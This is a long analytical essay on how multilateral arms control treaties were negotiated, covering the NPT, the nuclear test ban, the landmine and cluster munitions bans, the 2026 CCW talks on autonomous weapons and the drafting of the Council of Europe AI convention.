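The NPT was harder to negotiate because most of its obligations would fall on states that had no part in the private talks. The superpowers also first had to settle a dispute over a US proposal for a multilateral force, in which NATO allies would share in running nuclear-armed ships. The United States hoped the force would satisfy West Germany's wish for a say in nuclear defence, but the Soviet Union feared it would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons.

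Both governments still had good reasons to agree. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025) points out that each originally had a policy of not giving nuclear weapons to other states. Both wavered in the late 1950s, when the Soviet Union promised to help China get a bomb and the United States considered sharing weapons with its allies. A treaty would commit both to a policy they had already chosen.

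In *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999), Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who took part in the talks, describes how they began. By his account, Washington told its representative in Geneva in July 1966 to show his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, a possible text "on a personal basis". The representative was to add that neither man's opinion would commit him or his government. Roshchin thought the text was an improvement but noticed that it did not mention transfers to groups of states.

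In September, Gromyko and the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, agreed on the outline in New York. The treaty would prohibit giving nuclear weapons to a group of states but would not affect existing alliance arrangements or joint nuclear planning. Gromyko and Rusk set up a working group under Roshchin and William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. It usually met in Foster's room at the Waldorf-Astoria Hotel and continued almost until Christmas. The diplomats worked in English, and their governments had to approve everything they agreed.

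President Lyndon Johnson rejected the negotiators' first text, which expressly prohibited transfers through a "military alliance". He supported the treaty but did not want to humiliate West Germany or risk a split in NATO. After several more attempts, they prohibited transfers "to any recipient whatsoever". This ruled out the multilateral force without mentioning it. Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, said it did so "without poking the Germans on the nose". By December 1966 the working group had finished Articles I and II, which contain the treaty's central bargain, and nobody changed the wording afterwards.

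America's allies did not write those articles, but they influenced their meaning. Washington gave them interpretations under which the treaty did not forbid American weapons under American control on allied soil, consultation about nuclear planning, or a future European federation inheriting British or French weapons. The Americans passed these to the Soviets in April 1967. Roshchin replied that Moscow would not be bound by a unilateral reading, particularly on the European federation, but the Soviets did not challenge the rest. Their silence allowed Rusk to present the same interpretations to the Senate in 1968. Johnson joked that the Germans had practically written the treaty, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). Non-aligned countries had no comparable access to either superpower.

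### A draft with a blank article

The two governments took their text to the Eighteen-Nation Committee in Geneva, which they chaired jointly. The committee worked by consensus, but in practice the co-chairs agreed on recommendations and then presented them to the other members. West Germany and Japan were not members but sent observers, and Italy often raised West Germany's concerns.

On 24 August 1967 the co-chairs tabled separate but identical drafts. Both left Article III blank. It was meant to cover safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether a country is diverting nuclear material from power stations to bombs. The Soviets wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to carry these out everywhere. The members of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, already inspected one another and did not want a second set of inspectors. The Soviets distrusted this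 arrangement because every Euratom member belonged to NATO.

Leaving the safeguards article blank let the co-chairs show the rest of the committee that they agreed on the main points while they kept negotiating privately about the one that divided them. According to U.S. State Department records, American diplomats insisted that Euratom's system be preserved. The compromise of January 1968 requires non-nuclear states to accept IAEA safeguards but lets them negotiate the arrangements "either individually or together with other States", so Euratom could deal with the agency as a body.

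Governments outside the two-power talks made their largest gains between August 1967 and June 1968. The August draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty mentioned disarmament only in its preamble. According to *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, Mexico proposed an article committing the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, with specific steps that included ending nuclear tests and weapons production, and Sweden had the words "nuclear disarmament" added. The paper argues that the article would not exist without pressure from non-nuclear states. The superpowers replaced Mexico's list of steps with a general promise by all parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith", with no deadline.

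The treaty's right to peaceful nuclear energy was already in the August draft, and the United States had accepted Soviet wording for it, according to a summary published by the NonPro Archive (2023). Non-nuclear states won a more practical provision that requires all parties to help one another with equipment, materials and information. Brazil and India also wanted an exception for peaceful explosives but failed to get one, as nobody could show how such a device would differ from a bomb. Timerbaev quotes the Egyptian diplomat Mohamed Shaker, who concluded in his history of the treaty that the negotiating record is clear on this point.

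| Subject | The two powers' draft, August 1967 | What other states changed |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer or acquisition of weapons (Articles I and II) | Complete, from the 1966 working group | Nothing in the text; NATO allies obtained American interpretations |
| Safeguards (III) | Blank | Euratom members kept their own system, under IAEA verification |
| Peaceful nuclear energy (IV) | A right to research and use it | A duty to share equipment and knowledge, with attention to developing regions |
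| Peaceful explosions (V) | A statement of intent in the preamble | A promise to share any benefits, though not the devices |
| Disarmament (VI) | A statement of intent in the preamble | A duty to negotiate in good faith |
| Nuclear-free regions (VII) | A mention in the preamble | A separate article protecting the right to create them |
| Amendments (VIII) | A veto for every nuclear power and every member of the IAEA's board | No change to the vetoes |
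| Reviews (VIII) | One conference after five years | Further conferences every five years if a majority of parties asks |
| Duration (X) | Unlimited | Twenty-five years, after which a majority decides on extension |

Allies prevailed on the treaty's duration, where non-aligned states might not have. Italy and West Germany disliked a permanent commitment, and in 1966 an American negotiator had suggested a term of only five or ten years to make the treaty easier for Bonn to accept. Even 25 years was too long for Australia's prime minister, who did not want to give up the nuclear option without knowing how his region would develop.

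The two powers made no concessions on the veto over amendments. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversations* (1967) records that the Soviets chose this version of the clause two weeks before the two powers jointly tabled the draft. Non-nuclear states also wanted a binding promise that nobody would attack or threaten them with nuclear weapons. They received only a Security Council resolution and accompanying declarations about assistance to victims of a nuclear attack, all outside the treaty.

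### The General Assembly vote and entry into force

Brazil and India were members of the Geneva committee, and either could have blocked its endorsement of the treaty. Two days after the co-chairs, Foster and Roshchin, tabled the draft, Foster told Roshchin that he wanted the committee's recommendation. Roshchin replied that this would require unanimity, but that the co-chairs could submit the text to the UN General Assembly themselves and report on the debate, according to the notes on Brodie's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*. They did so in March 1968. The Assembly decides by vote, so a single objector could no longer hold up the treaty.

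But the superpowers wanted a large majority, so they still had to listen to other states. The United States tried to prevent further Mexican amendments during the Assembly's debate and only partly succeeded. The final revision, at the end of May, strengthened the articles on peaceful energy and peaceful explosions. On 12 June the Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against, and Argentina, Brazil, France and India were among those abstaining.

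The UN General Assembly's vote on the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not bind any state. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and more than 50 other countries signed the treaty on 1 July 1968. It needed ratification by those three powers and 40 other states, and entered into force on 5 March 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which gave France and China that status although neither had helped to write the treaty. Both joined in 1992.

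The NPT took far longer than the test ban to open up to others, and the states that joined could cite articles they had won. That probably helped make it one of the most widely accepted arms control treaties, with about 190 parties. But a few diplomats in a hotel room wrote its first two articles, which impose its most important limits.

### Who stayed out

India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. Exclusion from the drafting explains little of this. India sat on the Geneva committee throughout the negotiations, as did Mexico and Sweden, which both joined the treaty. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi wanted to keep the option of a bomb because India bordered both China and Pakistan. Pakistan would not join unless India did. Brazil's refusal likewise influenced Argentina and Chile, though all three South American countries joined in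 the 1990s, after civilian governments in Argentina and Brazil had settled their nuclear rivalry.

Who drafted the treaty did affect the terms that these governments were refusing. Only the two superpowers and Britain could have written a treaty that divided the world into states that may keep nuclear weapons and states that may not, and asked only the latter to accept compulsory inspections. India objected to this division on principle as well as on security grounds. Officials in Italy, an American ally, complained of "second-class status" in 1968. A State Department analyst also warned at the time that a country could legally acquire most of what it needed for a bomb, withdraw from the treaty and then build one quickly. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

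Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than governments feared. Before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, American intelligence thought that as many as 15 countries had reasons to acquire them. According to the National Security Archive's overview, five have since done so, including South Africa, which gave its weapons up. Two Norwegian analysts, Morten Maerli and Sverre Lodgaard, think the number would have been much higher without the treaty. The political scientist Etel Solingen credits it with some successes but gives more weight to domestic politics, especially leaders' concern for their own political survival. The evidence is not enough to separate the treaty's effect from that of American security guarantees, which also gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb. Even so, two governments drafted a text that led to a norm most states accepted voluntarily, which is a considerable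 achievement.

### The review conferences

Non-nuclear states had limited the treaty to 25 years so that they could reconsider the bargain. In 1995, the parties extended it indefinitely after the nuclear powers reaffirmed their commitment to disarmament. The extension made the treaty more secure, but non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to let it lapse if disarmament stalled. They now rely on a review conference every five years, where the parties customarily seek a final document by consensus.

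Only four of the eleven conferences, those of 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010, have agreed on a full final document. Disarmament has been a persistent source of conflict because non-nuclear states believe that the nuclear powers have not negotiated in good faith. But regional disputes caused the last three failures. In 2015 the United States blocked consensus over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

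The 2026 NPT Review Conference met in New York for four weeks and ended on 22 May without an agreed document. One paragraph of the eight-page final draft declared that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cites anonymous diplomats as saying that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and also objected that the drafters had dropped earlier language condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said other sections had also caused difficulties.

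Viet decided not to put the text to the plenary, which let him say that no state had blocked it. This spared delegations a public confrontation like the one Espinosa forced in Cancún by overruling Bolivia. It also meant that governments willing to accept the document never went on record in support of it. Viet called a third consecutive failure "disastrous" for the treaty.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, though they cannot ignore them. That advice is hard to follow when any party can hold up the whole document over its own dispute. Goodman's conclusion also suggests that the 1968 drafting is not the main cause of the recent failures. Iran and the United States would still have disagreed about paragraph 15 even if non-nuclear states had written every article. The unequal bargain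 matters more to what a successful conference could achieve, because Article VI sets no deadline for non-nuclear states to enforce and the amendment clause lets any nuclear power veto adding one.

The treaty's obligations do not depend on a final document, so inspections and the ban on acquiring weapons continue. Six months after the conference, however, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found the parties still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three subjects of the original bargain.

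## Weapons talks blocked by consensus

The Non-Proliferation Treaty can survive a failed review conference, but governments still writing a treaty have nothing to fall back on, so an objector can do more damage. Several arms control bodies in Geneva work by consensus, and since the 1990s a few governments there have repeatedly rejected texts that most wanted. Supporters have sometimes taken the text, or the whole subject, to another forum. In the talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026, they stayed and accepted a weaker text.

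### The nuclear test ban, 1994–96

The Conference on Disarmament succeeded the Geneva committee where the superpowers had presented their draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had 38 members when it began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests in January 1994, and any of them could block any decision, even a procedural one.

The five nuclear powers also met privately, mainly to discuss which explosions the treaty would forbid. They wanted to keep the option of small experiments to check that their warheads still worked. By most accounts the United States would have allowed a yield equal to about two kilograms of TNT, Russia about ten tonnes and France a hundred tonnes or more. No threshold suited all of them. In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced that France would resume testing in the South Pacific, which provoked protests around the world. That August France and then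 the United States said they would accept a ban on explosions of any size, and Britain and Russia later did the same. China wanted an exception for peaceful explosions until June 1996, when it gave this up in return for a clause that lets a review conference reconsider the question after ten years, by consensus.

The treaty therefore prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", wording close to what Australia had proposed in 1994. The nuclear powers understood among themselves that the ban meant zero yield, and American officials have since accused Russia of not observing that standard. Because the treaty does not define an explosion, other governments cannot settle the dispute from its text.

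By early 1996 the open negotiations had produced a draft with more than a thousand passages in square brackets. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador in the chair, replaced it in late May with a clean text of his own and issued a revised version on 28 June. China still thought the text made it too easy to order an inspection on another country's territory. Over the summer, American and Chinese diplomats agreed between themselves that at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve an inspection, and Ramaker added this to the text. He made almost no other changes after June.

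India had called for an end to nuclear tests since 1954 and took part in the negotiations throughout. But it objected that Ramaker's text set no date for nuclear disarmament and let the nuclear powers go on improving their warheads through computer simulations and laboratory experiments. It also objected to the conditions for entry into force, which required India's ratification. In August 1996 India refused to let the conference adopt the text, or even forward it to the UN General Assembly.

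Belgium then submitted Ramaker's text to the conference as a national document, which gave it official status without India's consent. Australia, with more than 120 co-sponsors, took the text to the General Assembly, which decides by vote. The Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Bhutan and Libya voted with India, whose ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said her country would not sign, "not now, nor later". All five nuclear powers signed on 24 September, the day the treaty opened for signature.

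Australia could move the text so quickly because the negotiations were over, every nuclear power supported the result, and the only remaining obstacle was the forum's rules.

### Why the test ban is still not in force

Although the test ban was adopted in New York, it cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. These are the members of the enlarged Conference on Disarmament that took part in its 1996 session and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia had insisted on a condition that covered India, Israel and Pakistan, because they did not want to give up testing while those three could still test.

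India replied that other governments had no right to make a treaty depend on India's consent after India had refused it. Australia avoided India's veto over adoption by going to the General Assembly, but under the treaty's text India and 43 other states could each block its entry into force.

Nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing at the end of 2025. India, Pakistan and North Korea had never signed the treaty. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified it, and the US Senate had rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, so the number of missing ratifications can also grow.

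The treaty has had some effect anyway. A preparatory commission in Vienna runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, but no country can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. Between India and Pakistan's tests in May 1998 and the end of 2025, only North Korea announced a nuclear test. The treaty is probably part of the reason, though the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had all stopped testing before 1994.

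### Landmines and cluster munitions

Governments that wanted to ban landmines, by contrast, had no finished text to move elsewhere, and several major military powers opposed a ban. Negotiations took place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework to which the parties add protocols on particular weapons. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, but the parties adopt each one by consensus. In May 1996, after a long review, they agreed on new restrictions instead of a ban. Anti-personnel mines had to be detectable, and those laid outside marked areas had to destroy or deactivate themselves. Governments could take up to nine years to comply with some of these rules.

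Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa that October. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by asking them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban, which surprised most delegates. About a dozen governments, including Austria, Belgium, Norway and South Africa, formed a core group to organise the talks. Austria wrote the draft, and the group presented it at a series of open meetings. Only governments that had endorsed the aim of a ban and the deadline could negotiate at the final conference in Oslo, while others could observe. The rules allowed adoption by a two-thirds majority, so no single government could block the treaty.

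Any government that supported the Ottawa group's aim could join it. Governments outside the group therefore had less reason to complain about exclusion than those left out of a Green Room meeting, where the convener picks the participants.

The United States joined the talks in August 1997 and asked for changes, including an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay and a right to withdraw in wartime. The other participants refused, and the United States withdrew its proposals on 17 September, the day before the conference adopted the treaty. In December, 122 states signed it. The treaty needed ratification by any 40 states and entered into force in March 1999.

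Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs, some of which don't explode when they land but injure people later. In November 2006, the CCW's review conference failed to agree on a protocol on anti-vehicle mines after what the Austrian delegate called five years of intensive work, according to the UN summary record. The conference agreed only to more expert discussions on cluster munitions. Norway then announced a separate process and invited interested governments to Oslo in February 2007, where 46 of them promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the treaty in Dublin.

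The negotiators of the Convention on Cluster Munitions made one large concession to the United States, which stayed out of the talks. American allies such as Britain, Canada and Australia feared that their soldiers would break the law by fighting beside Americans who used cluster munitions, so the convention allows its parties to join military operations with states that have not accepted it.

The CCW, which works by consensus, continued its own talks on cluster munitions, and in 2011 the United States backed a protocol there that would have prohibited only those made before 1980. About 50 governments objected that it would legitimise newer ones, and the proposal failed. Consensus can therefore also protect a strong treaty from a weaker alternative, as long as the governments that want the stronger rule are willing to block the weaker one.

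### What these treaties achieved, and who left

Neither the mine ban treaty nor the cluster munitions convention binds the United States, Russia, China, India or Pakistan. Even so, the parties to the mine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of countries that make them has fallen from more than 50 to about a dozen. The parties to the cluster munitions convention finished destroying their declared stocks by the end of 2023. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants of war fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, then rose to about 6,000 in 2024, largely because of wars in countries such as Myanmar, Syria and Ukraine.

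Russia has laid mines across eastern and southern Ukraine since 2022, and in late 2024 the United States agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a party to the mine ban treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Withdrawal takes effect after six months, so the three Baltic states had left by the end of the year and Finland and Poland by February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no suspension clause and does not let a party at war complete a withdrawal before the fighting ends. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, the first country to do so.

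About 160 states remain in the mine ban, including Norway, which borders Russia. The five that left all border Russia or its ally Belarus. The treaty worked best where governments did not expect to need mines, and it lost members where a neighbour outside it posed a military threat. A ban without the largest military powers can stigmatise a weapon and shrink the trade in it, but it does not protect its parties against an army that still uses the weapon.

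### Ten years of talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Governments began discussing these weapons in the CCW in 2013 and held informal expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the end of 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to any party and also works by consensus. At the next review conference, in 2021, governments failed to agree on steps towards new law. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority that included the United States and Russia of using the consensus rule to hold the majority "hostage".

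In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for governments to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. A few weeks later, 164 states voted for the first General Assembly resolution on the subject. The CCW parties then instructed their experts to formulate, by the end of 2026, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a statement to the General Assembly's consultations, called this a carefully crafted formula. It let supporters and opponents of a treaty work together without conceding anything.

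In *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*, the campaign Stop Killer Robots argued that the long mandate was meant to keep the subject away from the General Assembly, where military powers have no veto. That is an inference about motives, but the mandate did give governments a reason to wait. In May 2025, the Assembly held informal consultations in New York that were open to all 193 UN members, including the many that have not joined the CCW. Delegates exchanged views but did not negotiate a text.

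Drafting therefore stayed in Geneva. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. It worked much like a single negotiating text, although the group had no mandate to negotiate. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In March 2026 a group of African states joined them, which brought the total above 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

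This support did not make consensus easier. In a discussion of which weapons to cover, Austria warned that accepting a poor definition to reach consensus could damage the subject for decades. The United States replied that the group could have both quality and consensus, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. ThePrint reported that by March 2026 In den Bosch thought governments would realistically miss Guterres's deadline, and that he said even non-binding elements were hard to agree on. On 4 September, the last day of the final session, American and Russian opposition still led diplomats to doubt that the group would agree on a text, according to Le Poidevin (2026), *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*.

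The group did adopt its report that day. Under the elements, a responsible human chain of command must control such weapons, and users must set suitable limits on the kinds of target and on the duration and area of an operation. Users should also guard against bias in data and models, avoid trusting the machine's judgement too much, and be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. Responsibility cannot pass to a machine. These details come from 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the official documents.

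Most of this restates general principles of the laws of war, as the ICRC pointed out. The experts did not agree to prohibit weapons that target people. A prohibition on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had wide support but did not reach the final report. Human Rights Watch concluded in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the group's progress but was good enough to start negotiations.

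### The Seventh Review Conference, November 2026

Before the CCW parties met in Geneva on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the expert group negotiate a protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested two years. He and the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, held closed consultations with the missions in Geneva from 28 October, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

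The United States proposed a non-binding document instead. It argued that governments could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
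| Seven states led by Austria, Brazil and others | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| **Decision of the conference** | An "instrument" of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

On 29 October a committee of the General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW parties to move to negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained.

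Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the conference on its opening day. Russia blocked the agenda, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Much of the bargaining over the mandate took place in closed meetings.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of that proposal were in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon, a new version offered a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. That night, treaty supporters accepted first a text with "the presumption of a protocol" and then an instrument with binding and non-binding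 elements. At about two in the morning, the draft would have had the experts "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

Russia still refused, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions that would allow negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 on Saturday 21 November, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" in the text, and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

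Løvold's account is partisan and relies partly on corridor talk. Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia, but the account describes only Russian refusals on the last night. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The official document does not name the states that objected.

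The experts now have until 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus, and will first meet from 1 to 5 March 2027. Their report must recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The 2023 mandate asked only for elements of an instrument. But a single government can still block the experts' report, and then the parties' decision on it. The conference therefore did not start treaty negotiations, and governments missed Guterres's target. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the target as a date for launching negotiations, but the 2023 appeal was to finish them by then.

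Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" while conceding that others might see it less favourably. The Swiss government defended it as a step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. A large majority had agreed to give up the word "protocol", then "negotiate", then any mention of prohibitions. In return, they kept the subject under discussion in a forum that the United States and Russia still attend.

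### The case for staying

Governments that want to remain in the CCW point out that it includes most of the countries that are developing autonomous weapons. Japan argued in 2024 that effective rules needed the participation of all relevant states, including those with advanced technology, and that consensus decisions were essential to securing it. 日本時事新聞 adds that a protocol without Russia, North Korea, China and the United States would restrict Japan but not its neighbours' weapons. The countries that left the mine ban in 2025 had a similar worry.

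This argument is stronger for autonomous weapons because outsiders would find it hard to detect cheating. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but an autonomous drone may look exactly like one that a person controls, and a software update can turn one into the other. Compliance would therefore depend heavily on each army's own commanders and engineers, who are more likely to follow rules that their government helped to write.

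In 1995 the CCW's parties also adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, before such weapons came into use. The protocol had 111 parties in May 2026. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (August 2026), the ICRC was still urging governments to use the review conference to begin work on a new protocol.

A military power could let the others adopt a protocol and then decline to join it, as the United States did with several treaties in this history. In principle that makes consensus easier to reach, because a government can tolerate a text it does not intend to accept. Russia and the United States were not willing to do this in November. Even if they had not joined a protocol on autonomous weapons, other governments, courts and campaigners could have judged them against its standard, which would have hurt them politically.

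### The case for leaving

Critics of the CCW reply that talks there have already taken more than a decade. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, said after the November conference that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Amnesty International UK has called on committed states to start a process outside the CCW, like those on landmines and cluster munitions, and Løvold draws the same conclusion from the November conference.

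WTO members can offer a reluctant government something on another subject, and France could build a package in Paris. The CCW talks in Geneva dealt with a single subject, so the majority had little to offer Russia except weaker wording. Another two years under the same consensus rule will not change that unless Russia's or America's interests change.

Enough states are willing to negotiate for treaty talks to begin. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST, and the Ottawa process started with fewer. But voting to urge others to negotiate commits a government to very little, and some of the 163 states that voted for the October resolution would probably hesitate to sign a ban.

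The General Assembly can adopt a treaty by vote when consensus fails, as it did with the test ban. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a UN conference that worked by consensus, and within a week the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. In both cases negotiators had already finished the text, and the major powers had not blocked it. On autonomous weapons there is no finished text, and two of the strongest military powers are among the opponents. The Assembly could still start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, adopted in 2017. No state with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty.

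The landmine ban is therefore a closer precedent than the test ban. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably attract many countries and make it harder for their companies to sell weapons that target people. It would have the least effect on the armies most likely to use these weapons.

Governments can negotiate a separate treaty without leaving the CCW. Canada, Austria and Norway stayed in while they organised their own treaties, and the defeat of the weak cluster munitions protocol in 2011 shows that keeping their seats can help supporters of a stronger rule. The expert group will meet for only ten days in 2027, so the seven states behind the one-year proposal could draft their own protocol in the meantime. If the experts deadlock in 2028, a finished text would be ready for the General Assembly or a separate conference. The military powers would also have to weigh that alternative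 when considering another veto in Geneva. The main drawback is that small delegations would have to staff a second negotiation.

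## The Council of Europe's AI convention

Governments have adopted one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, which deals with AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights body of 46 states, based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union. Neither Russia nor China had a seat there when its Committee on Artificial Intelligence wrote the convention. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia in March 2022, a few weeks before the committee first met. Unlike the UN and summit texts on AI, the convention creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. As a framework convention, it sets general duties and leaves the details to national law and later agreements.

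### How the drafting group closed

An earlier committee worked with civil society groups, academics and companies from 2019 to 2021 on what a treaty might contain. The new committee, chaired by the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, took over its ideas. Only the member states could vote, but Canada, Israel, Japan, Mexico, the United States and others took part in the talks. According to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety*, 57 states and the EU helped draft the text, along with 68 representatives of civil society, academia, industry and international organisations. China, India and all African countries were absent.

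This membership was partly deliberate. In September 2022, Jan Kleijssen, a senior official, told delegates that there was a rare "window of opportunity" to set global standards, and warned that states that did not respect democracy and human rights might otherwise set them (Council of Europe, *2nd Plenary Meeting*, 2023).

The same minutes record that the committee created a Drafting Group open only to potential parties to the treaty, but they do not name the government that proposed it. *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the International Chamber of Commerce, which had observer status, attributes the proposal to the United States, with support from Canada and Britain. It adds that the committee never formally approved the proposal, although the minutes presented it as approved. The news site Euractiv reported that Washington wanted to keep countries' positions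 private. According to Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence*, Euractiv's anonymous sources also said that Washington had put pressure on the secretariat, which wanted an American signature.

Six organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Centre for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), protested and asked to join the Drafting Group or at least observe it without speaking. At the January 2023 plenary, four member states supported closer observation, according to the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023). ICC describes Slovenia and Austria as sympathetic, but says the other governments went along once Britain and the EU proposed keeping the group closed. Whatever happened in September, the committee therefore confirmed the arrangement in January with the excluded organisations present.

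Observers could still attend the plenary, which met before and after each drafting session. They were to receive the new wording with an explanation within a few days after each session, and could then comment and propose changes. They could not hear which government had asked for a change or what it had offered in return.

Access soon narrowed further. In February 2023, after leaks that included individual delegations' positions, the secretariat raised the classification of the committee's papers from "restricted" to "confidential", according to the Council of Europe's *4th Plenary Meeting* (2023), but the committee published its current draft at the same meeting. In June the committee added informal drafting sessions between plenaries, to which outsiders could contribute only in writing, according to the Council of Europe's *6th Plenary Meeting* (2023).

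Unlike the Green Room, the Drafting Group was open to every government in the committee, so none of them had to accept a text that others had written in its absence. It excluded the people who would be affected by the treaty or campaign for it, and countries that had never been invited to Strasbourg. The biosafety negotiators had let campaigners and companies watch the coalitions bargain, and they still finished a treaty.

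### The argument over private companies

Schneider's first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft* (2022), applied to AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". At the first reading that September, some delegations objected and wanted to focus on public authorities. The business group ICC, in its *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), already thought it highly likely that each state would choose its own mechanism for regulating companies.

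The United States wanted the treaty to cover only the public sector unless a state chose to extend it to companies. The EU opposed this, according to Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (2023). The EU was completing its own AI Act, which regulates companies directly, so it had little to lose from a broad treaty. Congress had passed no comparable law, so a treaty limited to government use would probably have been easier for the United States to carry out.

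By December 2023 the closed group had narrowed the question of whom the treaty would cover to three options, which appear in the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Option A covered public authorities and private companies alike. Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and asked states only to take "appropriate steps" on private companies. Option C covered both in principle but let states deal with companies "progressively". The draft did not identify which governments supported each option.

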